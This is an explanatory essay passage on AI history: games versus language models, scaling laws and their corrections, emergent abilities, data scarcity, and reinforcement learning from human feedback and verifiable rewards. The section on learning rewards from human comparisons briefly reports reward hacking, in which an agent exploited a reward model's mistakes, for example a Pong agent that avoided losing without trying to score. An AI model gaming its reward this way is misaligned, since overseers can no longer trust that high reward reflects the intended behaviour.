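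Karpathy's part of Universe was an agent for web pages, and he now thinks the project came "way too early". Random clicking almost never completes a task on a web page, so rewards are rare. In his view, the agent lacked a good internal representation of what it was looking at. Present-day agents that use computers get this from pretraining on text and are then trained with reinforcement learning. Pretraining covers things like what a "Submit" button is for, so the model is much more likely to do something useful on its first attempts.

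Patel objected that animals make sense of the world without labels or text, so perhaps AI should learn from scratch too. Karpathy replied that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, which it cannot have learned through reward. Evolution had built the ability in, and he regards pretraining as a crude but practical substitute for evolution. Patel pointed out that evolution supplies a way of learning more than it supplies knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed, but said that pretraining provides both, and that the knowledge may get in the way.

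His explanation of Universe's failure is convincing, since later agents succeeded on similar tasks after pretraining. But "misstep" is too harsh, because when OpenAI released Universe, the transformer did not exist and no laboratory had a language model that could have served as a starting point. The game research also produced tools for the language models that replaced it. OpenAI trained its Dota agent with an RL algorithm called proximal policy optimization, and later used the same algorithm to train language models on human preferences. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind had first tested training on human preferences in 2017, on Atari games and simulated robots.

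Brockman sees more continuity. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, he recalled that in 2015 OpenAI's founders already wanted an agent that would see a screen, use a keyboard and mouse, and handle any task. He believes GPT-6 Astra has made this practical. He and Karpathy agree about the goal and the order of training that worked, but disagree about whether the years spent on games were a mistake. The surviving emails do not settle that disagreement, because no one can know how quickly OpenAI would have reached GPT-3 without the work on games.

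### The argument that compute beats cleverness

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, gave the best-known argument for scale in a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson", in March 2019. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Chess programs won through massive search rather than an understanding of strategy. In Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers spent years encoding what they knew, but search or learning on more powerful hardware overtook their methods. Built-in knowledge helps at first, Sutton wrote, but progress then levels off, while the price of computation keeps falling.

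Sutton's essay cannot have started OpenAI's move towards language models, though people often cite it in their favour. It appeared a month after GPT-2, and Sutskever had expressed much the same view of hardware in 2017. It also isn't an argument for text over games. AlphaZero illustrates Sutton's point as well as GPT-3 does, and arguably better, since it learned without human data. Sutton wants systems that learn from their own experience, which is why Patel put the case for animals on his behalf.

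Dario Amodei, who led much of OpenAI's research on language models, made a related argument in an internal memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". According to his later descriptions, he argued that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients: compute, plenty of varied data, long enough training, and an objective that keeps producing gains as these increase. The memo was not specifically about language, and RL in games could also meet its conditions. Amodei has dated it to 2017, but he has also recalled that GPT-1 had just come out, which would place it in mid-2018. If he wrote it in 2017, he would have been guessing about language models, without GPT-1 as a first result to go on.

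Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Three of the other founders, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, had written OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws with him, and the first two names on the GPT-3 paper were Brown and Ben Mann, another founder. The founders have attributed their departure mainly to concerns about safety and the company's direction, so the departure was not about games. But they built the new company around large language models from the start. That choice is better evidence of their beliefs than any later interview, because they took the risk before ChatGPT existed.

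Amodei and Brockman's success also affects which accounts get recorded. Interviewers ask them how they knew that scale would work, but few people now ask the researchers who were just as confident about robot hands or agents that invent their own language why they believed in those projects. In the 2017 emails, text prediction was at most one of several projects, and reading only the lines that came true can make the emails seem more prescient than they were.

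### Hassabis's doubts about language

DeepMind's leaders had more principled reasons for preferring games. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of the company, draws on almost three years of conversations with its co-founder Demis Hassabis, held after the release of ChatGPT. It also cites a much older document, his original business plan for DeepMind, in which Hassabis called the idea that language is "intelligence expressed" mistaken.

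One of Hassabis's objections was the grounding problem. An AI system of the 1990s might store the fact that a dog has legs, but it had no way to connect the word "legs" with the legs in a picture. He thought that reading had similar limits. Someone who had read all of Wikipedia would know a great deal, but might not understand how heavy a glass feels or that it smashes when it falls. He concluded that a machine had to act in the world, either as a robot or in a simulation like a game.

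He also thought that human life was too varied for any collection of text to cover. If asked, he would have put the range of possible human behaviours at something like 10⁵⁰ bits of information. The internet contains roughly 14 trillion words, or about 10¹³, and he would have expected a model trained on them to be pathetic.

Hassabis now says he was wrong on both counts. He thinks language is more grounded than he had realised, partly because people who have experienced the world give language models feedback on their answers. He also thinks human behaviour is less varied than he had assumed, since a few trillion tokens were enough to capture most of it.

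His admission that the models exceeded his expectations is credible, because it is embarrassing for the head of a leading laboratory. His explanations are more doubtful. GPT-3 could answer questions and follow examples before OpenAI trained it on anyone's feedback, so any grounding it had must have come mainly from the text, which was also written by people with experience of the world. The number of words on the internet also doesn't measure the range of human behaviour. A model may do well on 14 trillion words because it generalises from them, or because people write mostly about a limited part of what they do. Neither would show that the words cover nearly everything people do. Someone who still shares his original doubts could add that a model able to describe how a glass falls may not be able to catch one.

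Hassabis had given a rather different account in TheWrap's *Can Demis Hassabis Save Google?*, from early 2024. He said that DeepMind had always done frontier work on the kind of learning that language models use, and that only the engineering and scaling should have come "harder and earlier". Former employees told the same reporter that DeepMind had not taken generative models seriously enough. One of them, Tejas Kulkarni, added that hardly anyone in the field respected such models at the time, and that they had not yet shown enough promise to justify a large investment.

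Attitudes to engineering may also have played a part. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". The reviewer believes that DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind as a result.

### DeepMind's language models and the merger with Google Brain

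DeepMind was building large language models earlier than these accounts suggest. It trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, in November and December 2020, about six months after the GPT-3 paper. Gopher was larger than GPT-3 and used nearly twice the compute, but DeepMind did not publish it until December 2021. In March 2022 it presented Chinchilla, a smaller model that outperformed Gopher after training on more text. The scale of this work shows that DeepMind took language models seriously, at least as research. Part of its apparent delay was therefore in releasing models rather than in training them.

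A year after GPT-3, some of DeepMind's leading researchers were still committed to reinforcement learning. In "Reward is Enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that pursuing reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. In their example, a squirrel that has to collect and store nuts needs to see, remember, plan and deal with other squirrels, so a sufficiently good learner with that one goal would acquire all of these abilities. They doubted that predicting text was enough even for language, because people use language to get things done. The paper contains no experiments, and AlphaZero and related systems support its hypothesis only within games.

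DeepMind's Gato, from May 2022, combined the two approaches. Scott Reed and colleagues converted text, images, joystick presses and the movements of a robot arm into tokens, and trained a single transformer with 1.2 billion parameters to predict them. It could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with the same weights, and it reached at least half of an expert's score on 450 of 604 control tasks. Gato could do a wider range of tasks than DQN and MuZero, but it learned by imitation. Much of its data came from specialised RL agents that had already mastered the tasks, and it usually performed worse than they did. Nando de Freitas, who had worked on Gato, nevertheless declared on Twitter that "the game is over" and that what remained was mostly a matter of scale, though DeepMind's researchers evidently disagreed with one another about how to reach AGI.

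Google's internal divisions also slowed it down. The transformer came from Google, mainly from Google Brain, but Brain and DeepMind, Google's other AI laboratory, communicated badly. A former DeepMind engineer told TheWrap about getting into trouble for writing a paper with someone at Brain. Google also had its own chatbot, LaMDA, which it used internally but did not release.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and was surprised by its success. Brockman told Stratechery that the company had been paying about 200 people to test the chatbot, and that he mainly wanted to get the infrastructure working before the launch of GPT-4, which had finished training in August. Public demand therefore cannot explain why OpenAI had turned to language models years before, though it helps explain what Google did next. Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" about five months after the launch, according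 to the LessWrong review.

In April 2023 Google merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. A practical reason, according to TheWrap, was that large language models need so much compute that dividing it between two laboratories would have held both back. The combined laboratory released Gemini, its answer to OpenAI's GPT models, that December. Hassabis told TheWrap that agents were still "what you need for intelligence" and that DeepMind's years of work on games had made it expert in building them. He said the next step was for systems like Gemini to pursue goals on a user's behalf, such as booking a holiday.

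## Measurements of how language models improve with scale

OpenAI had a quantitative reason to expect GPT-3 to improve on GPT-2. Its researchers had fitted scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model, the data and the compute grow. These laws are among the best evidence for the path claim because they let researchers predict a model's loss before training it, but connecting that loss with ability takes further evidence.

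### Fitting a curve to many small models

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated favourably. The researchers measured each model's loss on about 660 million tokens kept out of training.

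When they plotted the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of the number of parameters, the points lay close to a straight line. A straight line on such a plot is a power law. For models with plenty of training text, the fit was

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where L is the loss and N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that convert tokens into lists of numbers. The large constant depends on the tokenizer and has no deeper meaning. The exponent, 0.076, determines how fast the loss falls. According to the formula, a model with 10 million parameters has a loss of 3.37, one with 100 million has 2.83, and one with a billion has 2.38, so each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 0.84. In terms of probabilities, the smallest of these models typically gives the true token about 3%, and the largest about 9%. To extrapolate, a researcher extends the line. At 10 billion parameters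 it gives a loss of 1.99, although nobody in the experiment had trained a model that large.

Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050. The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude. Under this law, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

The details of the network had little effect on the loss. Varying the ratio of a transformer's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. Recurrent networks did as well as transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones. Although the models had trained only on web pages, they improved at nearly the same rate on books and Wikipedia articles.

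GPT-3 was a strong test of the compute law because it extended the range by two orders of magnitude. Brown and colleagues found at most a slight departure from the predicted line. Kaplan and colleagues had seen no sign of flattening in their own data, but they had pointed out that the line must flatten eventually, since more than one word can reasonably follow most sentences and no model can always predict which one the writer chose.

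### Dividing compute between parameters and text

The compute C needed to train a model with N parameters on D tokens is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

For each token in training, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. With a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must therefore train on less text.

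Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to train larger models. They calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice for two years. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 1.7 tokens per parameter, and DeepMind trained Gopher on 1.1.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. One of their methods was to train models of many sizes on each of nine compute budgets. Models that were too small lacked capacity, and models that were too large used up the budget after too few tokens, so the loss for each budget was lowest at a size in between. The best number of parameters and the best number of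 tokens each grew roughly in proportion to the square root of compute, so with ten times the compute, both would increase about 3.2 times.

They also fitted a single formula to all the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because language itself is unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite number of parameters N, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite number of tokens D. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

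To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with nearly the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters. The formula gives these predictions:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
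| Loss from limited size (A/N^α) | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited text (B/D^β) | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted total loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text. With these constants, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's.

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. Seventy-three forecasters had expected that even more than a year later, the best score would be only 63.4%. On 62 tasks from a collection called BIG-bench, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. But it did worse than Gopher on college mathematics and formal logic in MMLU, and on mathematical induction and logical arguments in BIG-bench, so a lower loss did not improve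 every skill.

The comparison is strong evidence for the new way of dividing compute, because the researchers made the prediction before training the model. However, it involved only one pair of large models. Chinchilla also used a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, so part of its advantage did not come from the amount of text.

### Why the two laws disagreed

Both groups had trained transformers on web text and measured the same loss, but their results disagreed. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model, so when they judged a run partway through, its learning rate was still too high for small adjustments. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this made short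 runs look worse than they should, and also noted that many of Kaplan's models were very small.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with over 900 training runs and found that it accounted for little of the gap. They first reproduced the original result, in which the best model size grew as compute to the power of about 0.84 to 0.86. (Kaplan and colleagues had obtained 0.88 before an adjustment that brought it down to 0.73.) Porian and colleagues then corrected one thing at a time:

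- Kaplan's group had left the final layer out of its compute count. In the smallest models this layer accounts for most of the work, so they looked much cheaper than they were. Counting it lowered the exponent to 0.70.
- Training began with a warm-up period of low learning rates that was too long for small models, which had to use extra text just to get through it. Shortening it lowered the exponent to 0.60.
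- Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, lowered it only to 0.57.
- Choosing the optimizer's settings separately for each model size, without any such schedule, brought it to about 0.50 on one dataset and 0.52 on the other, which agrees with Hoffmann's result.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed more of the discrepancy to how Kaplan's group counted parameters. They started from Hoffmann's formula, left out the same parameters as Kaplan and simulated models in the same range of sizes. This alone produced exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. Both accounts imply that small errors for the smallest models changed the slope of the whole line. Researchers had extended that line to models a hundred times larger, so the industry trained several very large models on too little text.

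Hoffmann's paper also contained an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed that its published formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, while the paper's other two methods and Chinchilla itself used about 20. The original data were not public, so they recovered 240 data points from the colours of the dots in one of the paper's graphs and refitted the formula.

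They identified two causes. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The program that searched for the best constants had also stopped too early, as one of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed. The early stop explained the paper's implausibly small uncertainties, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The new values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. They give losses of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla's loss is still lower, but by less than half the original margin. An infinitely large model trained on Gopher's text would now have a slightly lower loss than Chinchilla. The new fit still supports the practical advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that this advice also holds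 when the analysis is deliberately altered in various ways. Extrapolation to training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP is less certain, because the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues allows anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at that scale.

### What GPT-3 could do with a few examples

A falling loss would matter little if nothing else improved, so Brown and colleagues tested their eight models, the largest of which was GPT-3, on dozens of datasets. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens, and prompts could usually fit 10 to 100 worked examples.

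Larger models benefited more from additional examples. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with only an instruction and 86.4% with examples, while the previous record was 68.0%. The same examples lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points. Models thus gained the ability to use examples as they got larger, which somewhat supports the claim that they have general intelligence.

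Brown and colleagues also invented tasks that were unlikely to appear in the training text. In one, the model had to recover a word with a random space or punctuation mark inserted after every letter. GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time when given only an instruction and 67% when given 100 examples in the prompt. This is better evidence of learning from the prompt than its results on trivia questions, which the model could answer from memory.

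GPT-3's arithmetic was more uneven. When shown examples, it got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80% of three-digit ones, about 25% of four-digit ones and about 10% of five-digit ones. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so memorised answers can explain very little of its accuracy. GPT-3 often went wrong by failing to carry a 1, which looks like a faulty calculation. But a person who has learned to carry can usually add five-digit numbers too, only more slowly. The model had evidently learned something about addition, but not the general procedure.

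GPT-3 failed at some tasks. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance, however the researchers phrased the question. None of the eight models could read a word spelled backwards. This is partly because the tokenizer gives the model chunks of words instead of letters, but GPT-3 managed other tasks despite this limitation. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests that includes the one on word meanings, it averaged 71.8, compared with 89.0 for the best systems trained specifically for those tests.

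The researchers had tried to remove the test questions from the training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They estimated that this contamination had little effect on most tests, and they marked or withheld the results they trusted least.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Scores rose smoothly with model size on most tasks, but not on arithmetic. The 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit additions and subtractions only half the time and harder problems less than 10% of the time, so the scores of the seven smaller models would not have led anyone to predict GPT-3's results.

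*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, researchers cannot predict such an ability by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. This appealed to people who believed in the path claim, because it suggested that further scaling might produce abilities that current models show no trace of. The same unpredictability worried people concerned about safety.

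Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a correct answer is five tokens long, that the model gets each token right with the same probability, and that the test gives credit only if all five are right. (Real errors are not independent of one another, but the simplification does no harm here.) The chance of a correct answer is then the per-token accuracy raised to the fifth power:

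| Accuracy per token | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.65 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 |

Accuracy per token rises by the same 0.15 with each row, but the test score rises far more in the last step than in the first. A model that improves steadily therefore seems to learn the task all at once. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results with measures that give partial credit and found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some real jumps could exist.

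The choice of models can also exaggerate a jump. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that a steep curve looks like a sudden leap when researchers have only a few points along it. This probably applies to GPT-3's arithmetic, where the apparent jump falls between the two largest of the eight models. The largest was more than 13 times the size of the second largest, while each earlier step was at most a threefold increase.

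Some jumps in performance remain even under a measure that can rise gradually. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval. Besides accuracy, it recorded one such measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This probability barely changed until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then it rose. The paper proposed defining an emergent ability by this loss threshold instead of by model size.

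That result weakens the claim that emergence is only an illusion of scoring, but it doesn't refute the reasoning behind that claim. If an exam question requires the model to recall two facts and combine them, the probability of the right option would stay near chance until all three steps worked fairly well. Each step could still improve gradually inside the network without showing up in either measure.

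The dispute hardly matters to someone using a model, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. It matters more for forecasting, because if the underlying progress is smooth, researchers who find the right measure can anticipate an ability. In practice, they often find that measure only after the ability has appeared.

### From prediction error to intelligence

The scaling hypothesis is the idea that a simple design such as the transformer will develop increasingly sophisticated abilities if developers keep adding parameters, data and compute. The writer Gwern Branwen defended it at length in a 2020 essay of that name, shortly after GPT-3 appeared. The idea soon gained wider acceptance. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, mentions that several participants expected the same trends to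 continue in much larger models.

Scaling laws support this hypothesis only in part. They predict how well a model will guess the next token, but the formulas have no terms for reasoning, planning or learning. Inferring general intelligence from a lower loss requires assuming that a lower loss improves performance on tasks and that good performance on those tasks amounts to general intelligence. The first assumption has reasonable support. Brown and colleagues found consistent gains across a broad range of tasks as the loss fell, and *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) cites later work that gives a formula relating pretraining loss to task performance. The dispute is over the second assumption, which measurements of loss cannot settle.

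Smooth curves of average loss can hide large changes in what a model can do, because the average covers all tokens and most tokens can be predicted with little reasoning. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on a calculation, and that a model goes from usually failing at these calculations to usually succeeding, with its probability for the right token rising from 0.1 to 0.9. Its loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but its average loss falls by only about 0.002. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 between training runs that differ only in their random starting point, so the change would be too small to notice. A model could also lower its average loss by the same amount by getting slightly better at spelling place names.

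Supporters of the scaling hypothesis argue that once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common facts, more of its remaining errors are in places that require understanding, such as the last line of a proof, so further progress has to come from reducing those errors. The argument is plausible, and GPT-3's arithmetic fits it. But the formulas do not show how much of the remaining error is of this kind or how much scale it would take to remove it. Some of the error may involve obscure facts, which a model can memorise one by one.

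A model whose loss equaled E would predict writing as well as anything can. That would be an extraordinary ability, but it is not the same as understanding text perfectly, because the model would predict people's mistakes as accurately as their insights. The formula reaches E only with infinitely many parameters and tokens. Two fits to largely the same experiments gave values for E of 1.69 and 1.82, a difference more than twice the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

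### Whether the text will run out

Hoffmann's correction made getting enough text a more urgent problem. With a thousand times as much compute, developers would need about 32 times as much text under Hoffmann's law, compared with only about six times under Kaplan's. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model with a trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion tokens and one with ten trillion parameters on 216 trillion.

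Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have produced roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. The estimate is rough, but simple arithmetic gives similar dates. The ten-trillion-parameter model would take about 22,500 times as much compute as Gopher, which was trained in late 2020. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán, also of Epoch AI, found that the compute used for leading models was growing four- to fivefold each year. At that rate, developers would have enough compute for the ten-trillion-parameter model in 2027 or 2028.

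In a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, Sutskever said that pretraining as we know it would end, because computers keep improving while there is only one internet. He compared text to a fossil fuel. The remark attracted attention because few people had done more to promote scaling. But by then he had left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, a company looking for a different approach, so he also had an interest in saying it.

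Text, unlike fuel, can be reused, so the limit is less strict than the comparison implies. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that models can train on the same text about four times with almost as much benefit as from new text, after which the benefit shrinks. Developers can also generate text with existing models or use images and video. Some researchers now study the case in which text is scarcer than compute. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, examines scaling laws for this case and regularization, a set of techniques that discourage a model from memorising its training data. But developers often train small models on much more text than Hoffmann's law recommends, because small models are cheaper to run for millions of users, and this brings the limit closer.

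If the supply of text does stop growing, larger models will not make up for it. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) compared a tiny transformer's predicted loss with the loss that Kaplan's formula gives for an infinitely large model trained on the same data. The two were so close that adding parameters would have brought only marginal gains. The experiment illustrates how a shortage of text would limit models, but it is far too small to show when frontier models will reach that limit.

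### Diminishing returns

Returns can diminish even with unlimited text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out in its account of Kaplan's law that each doubling of a model's size or its data lowers the loss by only a few percent. Hoffmann's formula is clearer because it separates out the loss that no model can avoid. If a developer divides compute well between model size and data, using ten times as much compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss. The next tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left.

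Returns in loss have diminished at every scale that researchers have measured, including the scales at which GPT-3 and Chinchilla made their gains, so diminishing returns are part of the trend and not a sign that it is breaking down. Diminishing returns in loss also need not mean diminishing returns in ability. Before GPT-3, some researchers had noticed that doubling the size of a model improved the record on LAMBADA by only 1.5 points, and concluded that adding hardware and data was not the way forward. Brown and colleagues quoted them in the paper that reported GPT-3's gain of 8 points with an instruction alone and 18 with examples. But even if the law holds perfectly, at some point a developer will decline to pay ten times as much for the next improvement.

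Outsiders cannot easily check whether the law still holds for the largest models, because the leading companies no longer publish their models' sizes, training data or losses. Extrapolating from smaller models is a poor substitute, because a formula can fit them almost perfectly and still predict the results of large ones poorly. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann's formula with a newer one on several collections of training runs. In one collection, Hoffmann's formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in the results, but its errors were about three times larger far outside the fitted range than inside it. Fitting it to a less complete selection of runs made the errors far outside the range four times larger again.

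In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied test scores instead of loss. They collected results on six tests for about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that the best models reach after post-training. On four of the six tests, a curve fitted to earlier models also described later ones to within 2%.

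The stable curves suggest that, more than a year after Sutskever's prediction, pretraining compute was still a good guide to what a model could achieve. But they suggest that several years of research had done little to raise the best score a model could reach on those tests with a given amount of pretraining. If so, a shortage of text would be a serious obstacle to further improvement on them. The curves also flatten towards the top, partly because no model can score above 100%, so they give little information about abilities beyond what the tests cover.

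Mathematics was the clear exception. The best math score for a given amount of pretraining compute kept rising throughout the period, so something else must have contributed. Better training data could explain part of the rise, but RL is the more obvious explanation. Developers had begun to add it after pretraining, and it works especially well on problems whose answers a computer can check.

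## Experiments that add reinforcement learning to language models

Reinforcement learning (RL) returned as a way to train language models that had already learned from text. Models trained this way became much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether RL gives them new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. The core claim is more plausible if the abilities were already there after pretraining, because otherwise predicting text was not enough to produce them.

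### Learning a reward from human comparisons

A game supplies its own reward, but nobody has written a formula for a good backflip or a helpful answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to judge an agent's behaviour and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their judgments. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, included Dario Amodei and Tom Brown. Their method repeats four steps:

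1. The agent acts in a game or simulation, and a program picks two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person chooses the better clip or marks them as equally good.
3. The reward model gives a number to each moment in a clip, and training adjusts it so that preferred clips get higher totals.
4. An RL algorithm trains the agent to collect as much of this predicted reward as possible.

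If the two clips have totals R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

For example, totals of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.88. As in pretraining, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, here the person's choice.

Agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well on simulated robot tasks as agents that received the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task that had no reward function.

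Agents can exploit a reward model's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. When the reward model learned only from comparisons collected at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, so the rallies became very long. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added human demonstrations and extended the method to nine games. Their agents beat human players on two of the games without seeing the score, but reward hacking still occurred.

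### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied this method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. For each pair, the reward model's loss was

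−ln σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w is its score for the preferred answer, r_l is its score for the other one, and σ turns the difference into a probability. This is the same rule as for the video clips, with whole answers in place of clips. In the last step, RL trained the language model to write answers with high scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the model that had imitated the contractors, which made the reward model harder to exploit.

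The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt contained worked examples. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

The small model had learned to do what the user asked instead of continuing the text in some other plausible way. It probably didn't know more or reason better than GPT-3. RL lowered the models' scores on several standard tests of reading and translation, though Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the training. The RL stage also took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of what OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested that the procedure "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to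 bring out with prompts.

Some of InstructGPT's behaviour supports this interpretation. More than 96% of its training data was in English, yet it could follow an instruction in French to write a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. RL had taught it very little French, so it must have combined a general habit of following instructions with language skills from pretraining. The researchers picked this example by hand and did not measure how often the model succeeded. The model also made basic mistakes. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories.

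Preference training can improve a model's abilities only to a point, because the reward depends on what raters like. A rater who cannot follow a proof may prefer a wrong one that looks convincing.

### Rewards that a computer can check

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with a known result or by running code against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model using rewards based on these checks.

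A common version, group relative policy optimization, takes a problem and samples a group of solutions from the model. Each solution gets a reward r, for instance 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The algorithm then calculates how far each reward lies above or below the group's average:

A = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each correct solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct solutions and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, without anyone having to show the model how to solve the problem.

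If all 16 solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. It is in the same position as the diver in deep-sea exploration before finding the chest. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 28% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and a single success makes the rewards differ, so the model can learn from them. A network with random weights would almost never write a correct solution. Pretraining therefore replaces much of the exploration that a game-playing agent has to do for itself.

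### Results from o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that works through a problem in a written chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI used RL to improve these chains of thought. It reported that accuracy rose steadily with more RL and with more time to work through each problem, but it disclosed little about the method.

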